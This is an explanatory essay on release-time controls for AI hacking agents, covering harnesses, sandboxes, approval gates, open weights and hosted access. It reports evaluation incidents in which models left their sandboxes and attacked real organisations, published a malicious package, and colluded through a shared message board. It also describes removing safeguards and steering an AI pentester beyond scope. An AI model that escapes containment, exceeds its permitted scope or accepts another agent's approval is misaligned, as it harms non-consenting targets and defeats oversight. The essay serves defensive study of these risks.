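# Release-time controls on AI models and tools against repurposing by third parties

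## From a contained experiment to a released tool

Release-time controls are decisions a developer makes, at or before the release of an AI model or tool, about what to release, to whom, when and on what conditions. They exist mainly because of repurposing, the use of a released model or tool for an end its developer did not intend or permit. Hacking is the clearest example. Researchers build AI systems that break into computers so that they can measure how capable such systems are and find weak defences before criminals do. A criminal who obtains one of these systems can use it to attack computers without their owners' consent. Developers have therefore gained most of their experience with release-time controls in cybersecurity.

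### The two parts of an offensive agent

An AI security experiment is a test in which an AI system attempts hacking tasks against computers that someone has set up or authorised for the purpose. It is related to penetration testing, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as authorised experts or AI systems simulating attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. Companies pay for this service, but in most countries the same actions are a crime without the owner's permission.

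The targets vary widely. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the system must get past a defence to find a hidden piece of information. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose machines and flaws form a chain of steps that an attacker must complete in order. Other researchers use real software. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test built on open-source mobile apps, AI systems attacked only copies that the researchers ran themselves, with each app's servers on isolated machines, so the tests affected no real users.

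The system under test is often an offensive agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out hacking steps by itself. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) lists the kinds of step as surveying a target (reconnaissance), using a flaw to get in (exploitation), turning an ordinary account into an administrator's (privilege escalation), moving on to neighbouring machines (lateral movement) and copying data out (exfiltration). A system that selects and carries out only some of these steps still counts as an offensive agent, but a chatbot that only gives advice about them does not.

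The model is the part that takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, keeps no memory between calls, and can request a tool but cannot run it.

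The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, runs any command in it, and sends back the output so that the model can propose the next command. In an offensive agent, the first command might list the machines on a network and the second might examine one that looks out of date. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

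Many researchers write "scaffold" where others write "harness", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats the two as one. It also counts two safeguards, the sandbox and the permission rules, as parts of the harness. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which machines, files and networks an agent can reach. The permission rules include any approval gate, a step at which the agent must wait for a human to allow an action. For questions about release, it is better to treat both safeguards as separate from the harness, because a person who downloads a harness can run it without them.

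The model and the harness can also be supplied separately. Some harnesses work closely with one company's models, as Claude Code does with Anthropic's, but others accept any model the user plugs in. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) observes that users of AI hacking tools can often customise or replace the model after the tool's release. So a developer who publishes a harness has published only part of an agent, and whoever downloads it will supply the model.

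### From the lab to a stranger

Suppose a small university group builds an offensive agent. It might look much like *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a real agent from a technical university in Vienna. Cochise has a harness of 630 lines of Python, short enough for one person to read in full. A planner keeps a running list of tasks and picks the next one. An executor turns that task into commands, corrects itself when a command fails, and sends a summary back to the planner. The commands run on a Linux machine inside a practice network of five Windows servers with common weaknesses. The harness runs on a separate computer outside that network, where the agent cannot tamper with its own code or logs. The researchers describe the network and the goal in a plain-text instruction called the scenario prompt.

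In the lab, the imagined group controls nearly everything. It runs the machines on both sides of the attack and chooses the target by writing the scenario prompt. It has also added an approval gate, so one of its members has to click before the agent runs a risky command. Only its control over the model is partial. The researchers decide which model to use, but if they pick a commercial one, a company runs it on its own servers and can see and refuse their requests.

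The group then writes a paper and puts the harness in a public code repository, where anyone can download it. The group has good reasons to do this, since other researchers can now repeat the experiment or compare several models fairly by running them through the same harness. At this point nothing is running, and there is no attack to control. The repository contains no model, only a setting where a user enters the name of one. It includes the scenario prompt as an example, and the approval gate is a few lines of code with nobody assigned to give approval.

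At this point the group can still edit or delete its own copy, and the company that runs the site can restrict access to it, though it may well see no reason to. GitHub, which runs one of the main sites of this kind, lets researchers post material on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, and assumes that they mean well. It restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually just by putting the material behind a login. It recommends, but does not require, that project owners add a warning and a contact address for complaints.

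Some weeks later, a stranger downloads the files and runs the harness on their own computer or a rented one. The stranger picks the model, rewrites the scenario prompt to describe another network, and controls the approval gate if it hasn't been removed. The university group has no part in these choices and will probably never hear about them.

Redirecting the agent this way takes very little work. Happe and Cito deliberately made the scenario prompt in Cochise easy to change so that researchers could move on to harder practice networks, and an attacker would edit the same text. *Recognition Without Mitigation* calls such agents "re-pointable". However, Cochise starts from a machine already inside the target network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. It cannot gain that initial access itself, so the stranger would have to get it some other way.

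Whether anyone else still has some control over the stranger's agent depends on how the stranger gets the model. With hosted access, the model stays on its developer's servers and people use it remotely, so the developer can log and filter requests and cut off users. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for models that people can reach only through a particular application. They list access that lets a user's own software send requests to the model as a separate category. The developer keeps the weights in both cases. A stranger with a downloaded harness would normally need the second kind of access.

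With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Open-weight models are not always open source, since developers often keep the training code and data private. A third party who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the machine, the model, the target and the approval button.

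### Experimenter, third party and target

The story has three people in it, and they want different things. The experimenter wants results that others can trust and build on, which is a reason to publish as much as possible, and also wants the lab's machines to survive the experiment. The third party is anyone outside the developer's team who obtains the release. This could be another researcher, a company that wants to check its own network, a student or a criminal, and the experimenter usually cannot tell which. The non-consenting target is the owner of a system that somebody attacks without permission. Targets have the most to lose from a release, and no one asks them about it beforehand. (They may also gain from it, if people who defend networks learn something useful.)

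Many papers use "third party" for the victim instead. When Happe and Cito write about attacks on "non-consenting third parties", they mean the people under attack, not the people who downloaded the tool. The two groups have opposite interests, so it helps to check which one an author means.

Publishing nothing would keep a tool from criminals, but also from third parties with legitimate uses for it. This is the problem of dual use, in which the same research or technology can serve both a beneficial purpose and a harmful one. Hacking tools are an extreme case, because a security tester and a criminal may run identical commands. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, which is not a property of the software.

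Happe and colleagues trace this tension to the 1990s, when some security practitioners favoured full disclosure, publishing flaws and tools openly so that defenders had to act. Software vendors preferred that researchers warn them privately and publish only once a fix was ready. The vendors' approach works reasonably well for a tool that exploits one known flaw, because there is a vendor to warn and a patch to wait for. It is poorly suited to an offensive agent, whose harness contains general instructions and tools and whose model works out the attack only when run against a target. The developer therefore has no particular vendor to warn and no obvious date after which publication becomes safe.

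### Accidents and deliberate misuse

An offensive agent can cause harm by accident or through deliberate misuse. In an accident, the agent does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as crashing a server, locking people out of their accounts or leaving the test network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in July 2026, agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. In deliberate misuse, the agent does what its user wants, and the user wants to harm someone. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, from malicious use.

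The distinction matters because of who holds the controls. An experimenter who fears an accident has good reason to keep the sandbox closed and to read a command carefully before approving it. After a release, both controls may belong to someone who intends harm and has no such reason. Happe and colleagues classify human approval as a safety measure and not a security measure, because it helps well-meaning users avoid damage but someone with bad intentions can simply approve the command. An agent that follows instructions more faithfully will probably cause fewer accidents, but it will also be more useful to an attacker.

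Some incidents fall between accident and deliberate misuse. A careless student might type the wrong network address and attack a stranger's server unintentionally. Or an outsider might plant instructions on a web page that cause an agent scanning the page to attack somebody else (security researchers call this indirect prompt injection). In the second case the agent's user is innocent, but the outsider intended the attack. For most harms one can still ask whether the person operating the agent wanted the outcome, and a precaution that depends on that person's cooperation is useful only if they did not.

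### The decision at release

Before releasing an offensive agent, or a model that could drive one, a developer therefore has to ask what a stranger could do with it that they could not do already. This difference is usually called uplift. The developer then has to ask which form of release would keep most of the benefit for researchers and defenders while helping attackers the least.

Happe and Cito argue that a harness as small as Cochise adds little, because the hacking ability comes from the underlying model, and that malicious users tend to use ready-made attack tools anyway. They may well be right, but this is a claim about what particular people can do with particular software, so a developer can test it. Testing therefore comes first among the release decisions.

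The developer next decides what form the release will take. A developer of a tool can publish only the findings, publish part of the code, give copies to people it has vetted, or run the tool as a hosted service. A developer who has trained or modified a model must also decide whether to publish the weights, which needs particular care because it is so hard to undo. The developer then sets access tiers, which tie each level of permitted capability to a level of identity checks and security requirements. The last decision is about timing. In a staged release, the developer opens the model or tool to successively larger groups and decides before each expansion whether to go ahead.

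The order matters because the early choices limit the later ones. A developer cannot sort users into tiers if anyone can download the whole tool, and cannot restrict access to a smaller group once the weights are public.

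## What sandboxes and approval gates protect

Sandboxes and approval gates exist to prevent accidents, the main worry when a developer runs an agent before release. Careful experimenters build them in several layers because any one layer can fail. In 2026 these protections failed at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and models under test broke into real companies' systems.

### Building the sandbox

The imagined university group first makes the Windows servers in its practice network disposable. It runs them as virtual machines (software imitations of computers), which it creates from a saved copy before each run and deletes afterwards. If its agent corrupts a disk or locks every account, the group loses only a copy. Fresh machines also stop one run from affecting the next, for example through a file that an earlier agent left behind.

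The group then cuts the practice network off from the internet and the rest of the university. Otherwise, an agent that can't find its target may look elsewhere and attack a real system, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The guidance for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes isolation the default for every cyber evaluation. It allows one outbound connection, to the interface the harness uses to reach a hosted model.

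Some experiments need network access, for example to a server from which the agent can install software. The usual solution is a firewall that drops traffic to any address not on a list of permitted destinations. This lets the agent download software without giving it general internet access. However, if a permitted server can reach the internet, an agent that takes over that server can too. The firewall also has to run where the agent cannot change its settings.

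Much of a hacking agent's job is to collect passwords and access keys and try them wherever it can. The credentials inside the sandbox should therefore not work outside it, and each run should have its own. The group's practice accounts use passwords that exist nowhere else, and the key used to pay for the hosted model stays outside the sandbox with the harness. An agent that finds every secret in the sandbox still can't log in to anyone's real account or interfere with another run.

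Scope limits cover systems that the agent can reach but should leave alone, such as the computer hosting the practice network. The scenario prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and the harness can check commands against that list. Anthropic advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is false, the tester has in effect told the agent that anything it finds online must be part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents stuck on an impossible task often look for one outside the boundaries. The firewall is still necessary because a model may ignore its prompt.

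The group also records every command, reply and network connection, and stores the logs on a machine that the agent cannot write to. Logs don't prevent the first accident, but they keep it from going unnoticed and happening again. A monitor that reads them while the agent works can end the run before a small breach grows.

Finally, someone checks the isolation before each run by trying to reach the outside world from inside the sandbox. This catches a sandbox that no longer matches its design, which can easily happen after a small change to the settings. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have the model look for ways out. The model first reviews the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner supervises closely, keeps the internet disconnected and ideally puts the sandbox inside a second one.

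### An approval gate at work

An approval gate is useful for actions that a fixed rule can't allow or forbid in advance. The group first has to decide which actions need approval. Reviewing every command would take someone all day, so the group exempts actions like reading a file on a practice server and requires approval for those that are hard to undo or could affect outsiders, such as deleting data, changing a password, publishing anything or contacting an address outside the agreed range.

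Suppose the agreed range runs from 10.0.5.1 to 10.0.5.50. The agent opens a settings file on one of the practice servers and finds a mention of a backup server at 10.0.8.14. It proposes to scan that address to learn which services the machine offers. The harness checks the address against the agreed range and, because it lies outside, stops the loop before the command runs.

The researcher on duty should now see the exact command, the address, the rule the command would break, and the steps that led to it. The model's own explanation can help, but it should come after these. It will probably be plausible, since backup servers are a sensible thing to attack, but it can't settle the main question of who owns 10.0.8.14. The address may belong to the university library if a student built the practice server from an old copy of a real one, and even a scan can crash fragile equipment.

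If the researcher denies the request, the harness doesn't run the command. It logs the refusal and tells the model that the address is out of bounds, and the agent has to pick another step. With only a bare error message, the agent might treat the refusal as a technical fault and try the same address with a different tool. A second attempt after a clear refusal is a good reason to end the run. If the researcher thinks the backup server should be a target, they should first get its owner's permission and change the written scope.

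If a researcher clicks "approve" by mistake, the firewall still drops the traffic. This works only if the approval gate and the firewall are independent. If the harness and the firewall read their permitted addresses from the same file, one typo in that file makes both allow the wrong address.

The approver can also be another model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called auto-review has a second model examine any action that needs elevated permissions. The second model either blocks the action or asks the user to decide.

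### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. An outside partner, Irregular, hosted the exercises. Each prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

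In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

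The logs existed, but nobody had examined them closely enough. Anthropic found the three cases only when it went back through 141,006 runs in late July, prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI. The two non-consenting targets it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Six of the runs involved a break-in. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. In August, the company found transcripts that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

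Anthropic has changed its mind about how far the models were at fault. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, as the models had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. In its September 2026 alignment assessment, it instead faulted the models for biased reasoning about whether the systems were real and for a willingness to do harm to finish a task. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its transcript, with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

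Either way, an experimenter can't rely on the model to notice a hole in the sandbox and stay inside. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

Anthropic says it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber evaluations and added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the practices above.

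These measures need adjusting when a test requires the internet. In the AISI incident, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no closed network to contain it. Such a test must rely on a clear scope and a monitor that can stop the run. For unreleased models, Anthropic now plans to work out with the tester beforehand whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope.

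### A shared service at OpenAI

OpenAI had tested its sandbox, which blocked direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents got out anyway. The weak point was an internal service that agents were allowed to use to install software. The service could reach the internet, and many runs used it with the same credential. Agents that were meant to work alone used the service to leave one another messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

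The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a very hard hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke in to look. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated (InfoQ, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*, 2026).

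Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion at the company by an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events but said it didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own tests until 20 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published a week later, traces the agent's two initial ways in and its movement through the company's systems.

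OpenAI treats the incident as a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do. But the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that it was an ordinary isolation failure, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes assume somebody will eventually break out, so they limit the damage in advance.

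Horatau seems right about the design. The flaws in the package service were new, so OpenAI could not have patched them beforehand, but it could have given each run a separate service with no route to the internet. His account gives less weight to the models' part. Ordinary hostile code doesn't send requests for help to other runs, and a designer who assumed that separate runs would stay separate could easily have missed the risk from a shared service. There was also another escape that month. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, it had described a case in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

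Afterwards, OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, with further controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network boundaries. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic because it comes from running the monitors on an incident OpenAI already understood.

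Hugging Face closed the two paths through which the malicious dataset had run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

### Approving too readily

The value of a human check depends on how carefully the person reads each request. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, sets in when prompts are frequent and nearly all of them are harmless. Approving each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log, at ten seconds apiece, would have taken one person about 47 hours without a break. In Anthropic's evaluations, only a handful of more than 100,000 runs went wrong, so someone who approved everything would have been right almost every time.

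OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run using the package service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access on 8 July.

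In a similar case at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, some of which rewarded models for cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Neither case involved permission prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about approval gates. But both called for the same kind of judgement, because a person had to decide whether to act on a warning when most earlier ones had presumably come to nothing and stopping would have held up the work. Another problem, according to Happe and colleagues, is that a user who hands a whole task to an agent approves it without seeing the steps inside it. They also expect companies that invest heavily in AI to prefer full autonomy and give up human approval.

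Automated approvers don't get tired, but they can be misled. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript the company tried, though these tests were also run after the fact.

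The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Approvals should therefore arrive through a channel that no agent can write to.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity that triggers a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This probably helps more than asking people to be vigilant, because an unsure responder no longer has to argue for stopping.

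### Judging someone else's experiment

Readers usually learn about containment from a few lines in a paper, or in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. In their audit of papers on offensive agents, Happe and Cito gave full marks for containment to papers that documented two independent measures and partial marks for one. Most papers report at least one. That is a sensible minimum, but it measures what researchers wrote down, and a sandbox can look fine on paper while its internet connection is open. A reader can ask for more:

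- **What could the agent reach?** "No internet access" is too vague. The researchers should name every service the agent could contact and say whether that service had a connection of its own. Happe and Cito also found four papers whose agents attacked a dedicated test system over the public internet, where an accident could hit an unrelated party.
- **Who checked the isolation, and when?** A check before every run is worth much more than a description of the design. If a partner hosted the test, it should be clear which of the two organisations did the checking.
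- **Would the second measure hold if the first one failed?** A line in the prompt about permitted targets and a firewall are independent. Two filters that read the same list are not.
- **Which safeguards were off?** Testers often remove them to measure what a model can really do, and this can change its behaviour a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT's customers get. So the stripped-down version needs stronger containment than the product does.
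- **What would have ended a run?** Look for who or what could stop it, how quickly, and what happened if nobody answered the alert.
- **How much of the logs did anyone read?** Without this, a statement that nothing went wrong means little. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations in August, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, none of which led to harm outside. Problems like these are probably common, so a paper that admits to a few is more believable than one that reports none.

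## Why those protections do not follow a released tool or model

A research group can pass every one of these checks and still publish a tool that is easy to turn against a stranger's network. The checks concern the experiment, and a release involves different machines, a different operator and often a different model. The argument for judging the two separately has four premises:

1. A sandbox belongs to the experimenter's machines and not to the tool.
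2. Whoever runs the tool picks the target and holds the approval button.
3. Whoever has the code can delete the approval gate.
4. A user can replace the model inside a harness with a stronger one that the developer never tested.

If these premises hold, the sandbox and approval gate that made the experiment acceptable don't protect a non-consenting target from a third party who means harm. This conclusion rests mainly on premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 addresses the suggestion that the developer should write a stricter gate, and premise 4 covers users who leave every safeguard in place.

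### The sandbox stays in the lab

The code that researchers publish includes very little of what contained their experiment. Happe and Cito isolated Cochise by how they set up their machines, but the program connects to whichever Linux machine the user names and sends commands there. The part of the experiment that needs substantial hardware is the practice network, which requires at least 32 GB of memory and roughly 190 GB of disk space. That rules out many students and academics, but not attackers, who can run the program against a target's existing network.

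Premise 1 is not true of every product, since a developer can ship a sandbox with a tool, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, Claude Code. But this kind of sandbox protects the user's own computer and files. A hacking agent must be able to reach its target. In the lab, the target was inside the sandbox with the agent, but a third party's target is outside, so any sandbox the third party keeps must let the agent reach it.

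A model's published weights include no containment, because they are a file of numbers. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the weights keep that training, but other people can remove it with further training.

### The operator decides

A system can require a human at every step, which seems like a strict gate, without anyone judging whether the step is a good idea. In the original version of PentestGPT, a harness that another group published in 2024, the model plans the attack and writes the commands, but a person has to run each one and report what happened. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested this version at the University of Virginia in *Big Enough to Break Out*. Their operator ran the commands that the system proposed and, by the rules of the experiment, never chose an action, corrected the model or changed the plan, because the researchers wanted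 to measure the model's planning and not the operator's skill.

An attacker does judge the steps, but by the wrong standard. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers chose the targets and approved the break-ins themselves.

The exception is an agent that an outsider has redirected with planted instructions. An approval gate can help a great deal in that case, because the person who approves or rejects the agent's actions doesn't want the attack.

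### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that safety traditionally means protection from unintentional harm, while security means protection from intentional harm. This is why Happe and colleagues count human approval only as a safety measure.

Lin and colleagues use two ways of checking a message to illustrate the difference between protecting against accidental and deliberate changes. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. The recipient repeats the calculation, and if noise on the line has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To prevent this, the sender can use a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that only the sender and recipient have.

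Anyone who controls the tool can satisfy an approval gate, just as they can satisfy the checksum. For the gate to stop an attacker, a developer would have to require something the attacker lacks, such as proof that the target's owner has agreed, and someone other than the attacker would have to check that proof.

How much a good lab record shows depends on whether the failure is accidental or deliberate. Engineers can often estimate the rate of accidents from past experience. But Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that an attacker may be able to cause a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. If an agent stays within its permitted targets in 10,000 runs, its developer has learned something about accidents, but almost nothing about what happens when a user changes the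 list of targets.

Qi and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing a safety measure just because attackers can get around it. Approval gates are worth including because they probably prevent a fair number of accidents among well-meaning users after a release.

The vocabulary is not settled. Some authors use "safety" for both kinds of protection, while others, including Qi and colleagues, use "security" mainly for protecting an AI system from outside attackers. A third party who downloads a harness has no need to attack it, because the copy is theirs. A developer might therefore truthfully report that an agent is secure, meaning that it resists planted instructions and tampering, even though this does not protect the people its own user decides to attack.

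### Deleting the gate

Users can often remove an approval gate without programming. Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an official setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that lets users turn off all of these prompts. Anthropic calls this unsafe in most situations.

If a tool has no such setting, the user can edit the code, as Lovelace and colleagues did for harmless reasons. The newer, autonomous version of PentestGPT checks each task that the model proposes. One check wrongly rejected tasks containing phrases like "do not read the flag", because it treated the mention of an action as a request to perform it. The researchers fixed the fault, and the same access to the code would have let them remove the check.

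A developer could publish only a compiled program, which people can run but not easily read. This makes its safeguards harder to remove, though perhaps not for long. Happe and colleagues note that open source code shows malicious users which safeguards to remove, but also that language models can now turn compiled programs back into source code.

The developer could instead make the tool get approval from a remote server before each attack. A user can easily delete that check as well, unless the server also supplies something the tool can't work without. For example, if the server runs the model, the check is much harder to bypass because a user who cuts the connection is left with only the harness.

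### A stronger model in the same harness

Researchers have good reasons to make models easy to swap. Happe and colleagues recommend that developers test every tool with at least two models, because otherwise nobody can tell the harness's contribution from the model's. Cochise makes swapping easy by using LiteLLM, a software library that gives models from different companies a common interface.

Some harnesses work with fewer models. Happe and Cito noted in 2026 that the current PentestGPT runs on top of Claude Code and therefore worked only with Anthropic's models. The original version does not have this restriction. Lovelace and colleagues used their university's computers to run it with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released well after the harness. This setup broke into the easiest of three practice machines in all five attempts and completed about half of the steps on the two machines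 it failed to take over.

They also ran the newer PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8, which took over all three machines. They stress that this comparison can't show how much a better model adds, because the harness and the degree of autonomy also changed. It does show that PentestGPT's developers had no say in which model another group put into their tool two years later.

Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to ask what this means for a developer's responsibility. A developer builds a hacking agent with the best safeguards of the day, which keep it from attacking systems outside its permitted scope. Later, a user replaces the model, or the company that hosts the model upgrades it. The tool's code hasn't changed, but the new model is capable enough to get around the safeguards. Happe and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably have predicted this outcome when the developer wrote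 the tool.

No one in this scenario needs to intend harm. The user may be a security tester who has every safeguard switched on and the network owner's permission. Premise 4 is therefore a problem even for safety in the narrow sense. The sandbox escapes at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents exploited previously unknown flaws, suggest that the new model's behaviour is plausible.

To judge whether the developer is to blame, Happe and colleagues first consider the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility, which addresses harms that arise from many individually innocent actions. By default, it holds everyone who causally contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended, though particular circumstances can override this. The developer would then share responsibility with the user and the company behind the model. But people ordinarily blame someone only if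 that person could have foreseen and prevented the harm. By that standard, blaming the developer would mean expecting them to know something nobody knew when they made their decision. Happe and colleagues conclude that the case for blame is weaker, but that the developer still contributed to the harm and may still have duties that come with the role. They also suggest that users who delegate work to an agent remain responsible for what it foreseeably does.

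This seems right for the case as described, but the excuse depends heavily on the problem having been unforeseeable. Few developers releasing a harness today can claim this. Although they can't know which safeguard will fail or when, they can expect stronger models. Happe and colleagues themselves report that existing tools improved sharply when a new generation of models arrived in late 2025. A tool's limited ability with current models is therefore a weak defence of a release that will stay online for years.

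Happe and colleagues want developers to publish a review of which actions the harness refuses, which it can't reliably refuse because the model's behaviour varies, and what someone could do by modifying the harness. Based on the thought experiment, they also favour proportionate limits on access to dangerous models and tools, at least until defenders are better prepared or effective safeguards exist.

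### Defaults, delays and gates on a server

One of the three main objections to this argument is that safe defaults may deter unskilled users. Many people never change a setting, and someone who relies on an AI tool because they can't program may not know how to remove a check. Premise 3 could therefore be false of most people who download the code, even if it is true of the code itself.

Only one person has to remove a safeguard, because everyone else can download the result. This has already happened on a large scale with open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original repositories of models whose safeguards somebody had removed, and 8,164 redistributions, more than two for every original. An earlier study of 8,608 such models, cited in that paper, found that the top 5% of producers accounted for 60% of them. A modified harness is a much smaller file than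 a model and at least as easy to share.

Safe defaults are still worth including, since they take little effort and will stop some careless or half-hearted users. It is hard to know how many, and a developer shouldn't count on them to stop anyone willing to search for a modified copy.

Approval gates slow down large-scale attacks only while they stay in place. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies can't read and approve every command, so he has more reason than anyone to delete the gate. Even an attacker who keeps some approval steps may lose little time. In one sequence from the espionage campaign, Anthropic's model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The pauses may even have helped the attackers, since the model often overstated its results and they had to check them.

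The most serious objection is that a check on the developer's own server does bind the user. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells an AI agent for penetration testing that runs on its servers. According to AWS's *Enable penetration test*, customers must prove that they own every web domain they want to test. They do this by changing the domain's records or its website, which an outsider normally can't do. They can also list outside services, such as a payment company, that the agent may contact but must not attack.

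This is much closer to the message authentication code than to the checksum, because the customer has to supply evidence about the target instead of clicking "approve", and AWS checks it on machines the customer can't edit. However, subdomains of a verified domain need no separate check, although companies sometimes point a subdomain at somebody else's server. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) also reports that a researcher got the agent to test websites the user did not control.

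A company that hosts only the model can also restrict its use. Anthropic's restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity work ended some of the Virginia group's early runs with Claude, and the researchers then obtained approved access through the company's Cyber Verification Program. Their runs with Kimi K2.5 faced no such restrictions. Lovelace and colleagues think defenders should worry more about the Kimi setup, although it performed worse, "because nothing gates it".

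The objection is correct, but the experiment still undermines the protections. AWS's gate works because AWS never hands over the tool and so decides who may use the agent, against which targets and on what conditions. Happe and colleagues, following the researcher Toby Shevlane, use the term structured access for hosted access that lets a provider control a dangerous capability. A developer who wants this protection has to choose hosted access before release.

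A developer who publishes a harness may hope to rely on protection from the companies that host the models. Happe and Cito point out in their discussion of ethics that these companies increasingly choose structured access to prevent abuse. This helps only if the third party uses one of those companies' models, and Cochise also works with models that run locally.

### What researchers report doing

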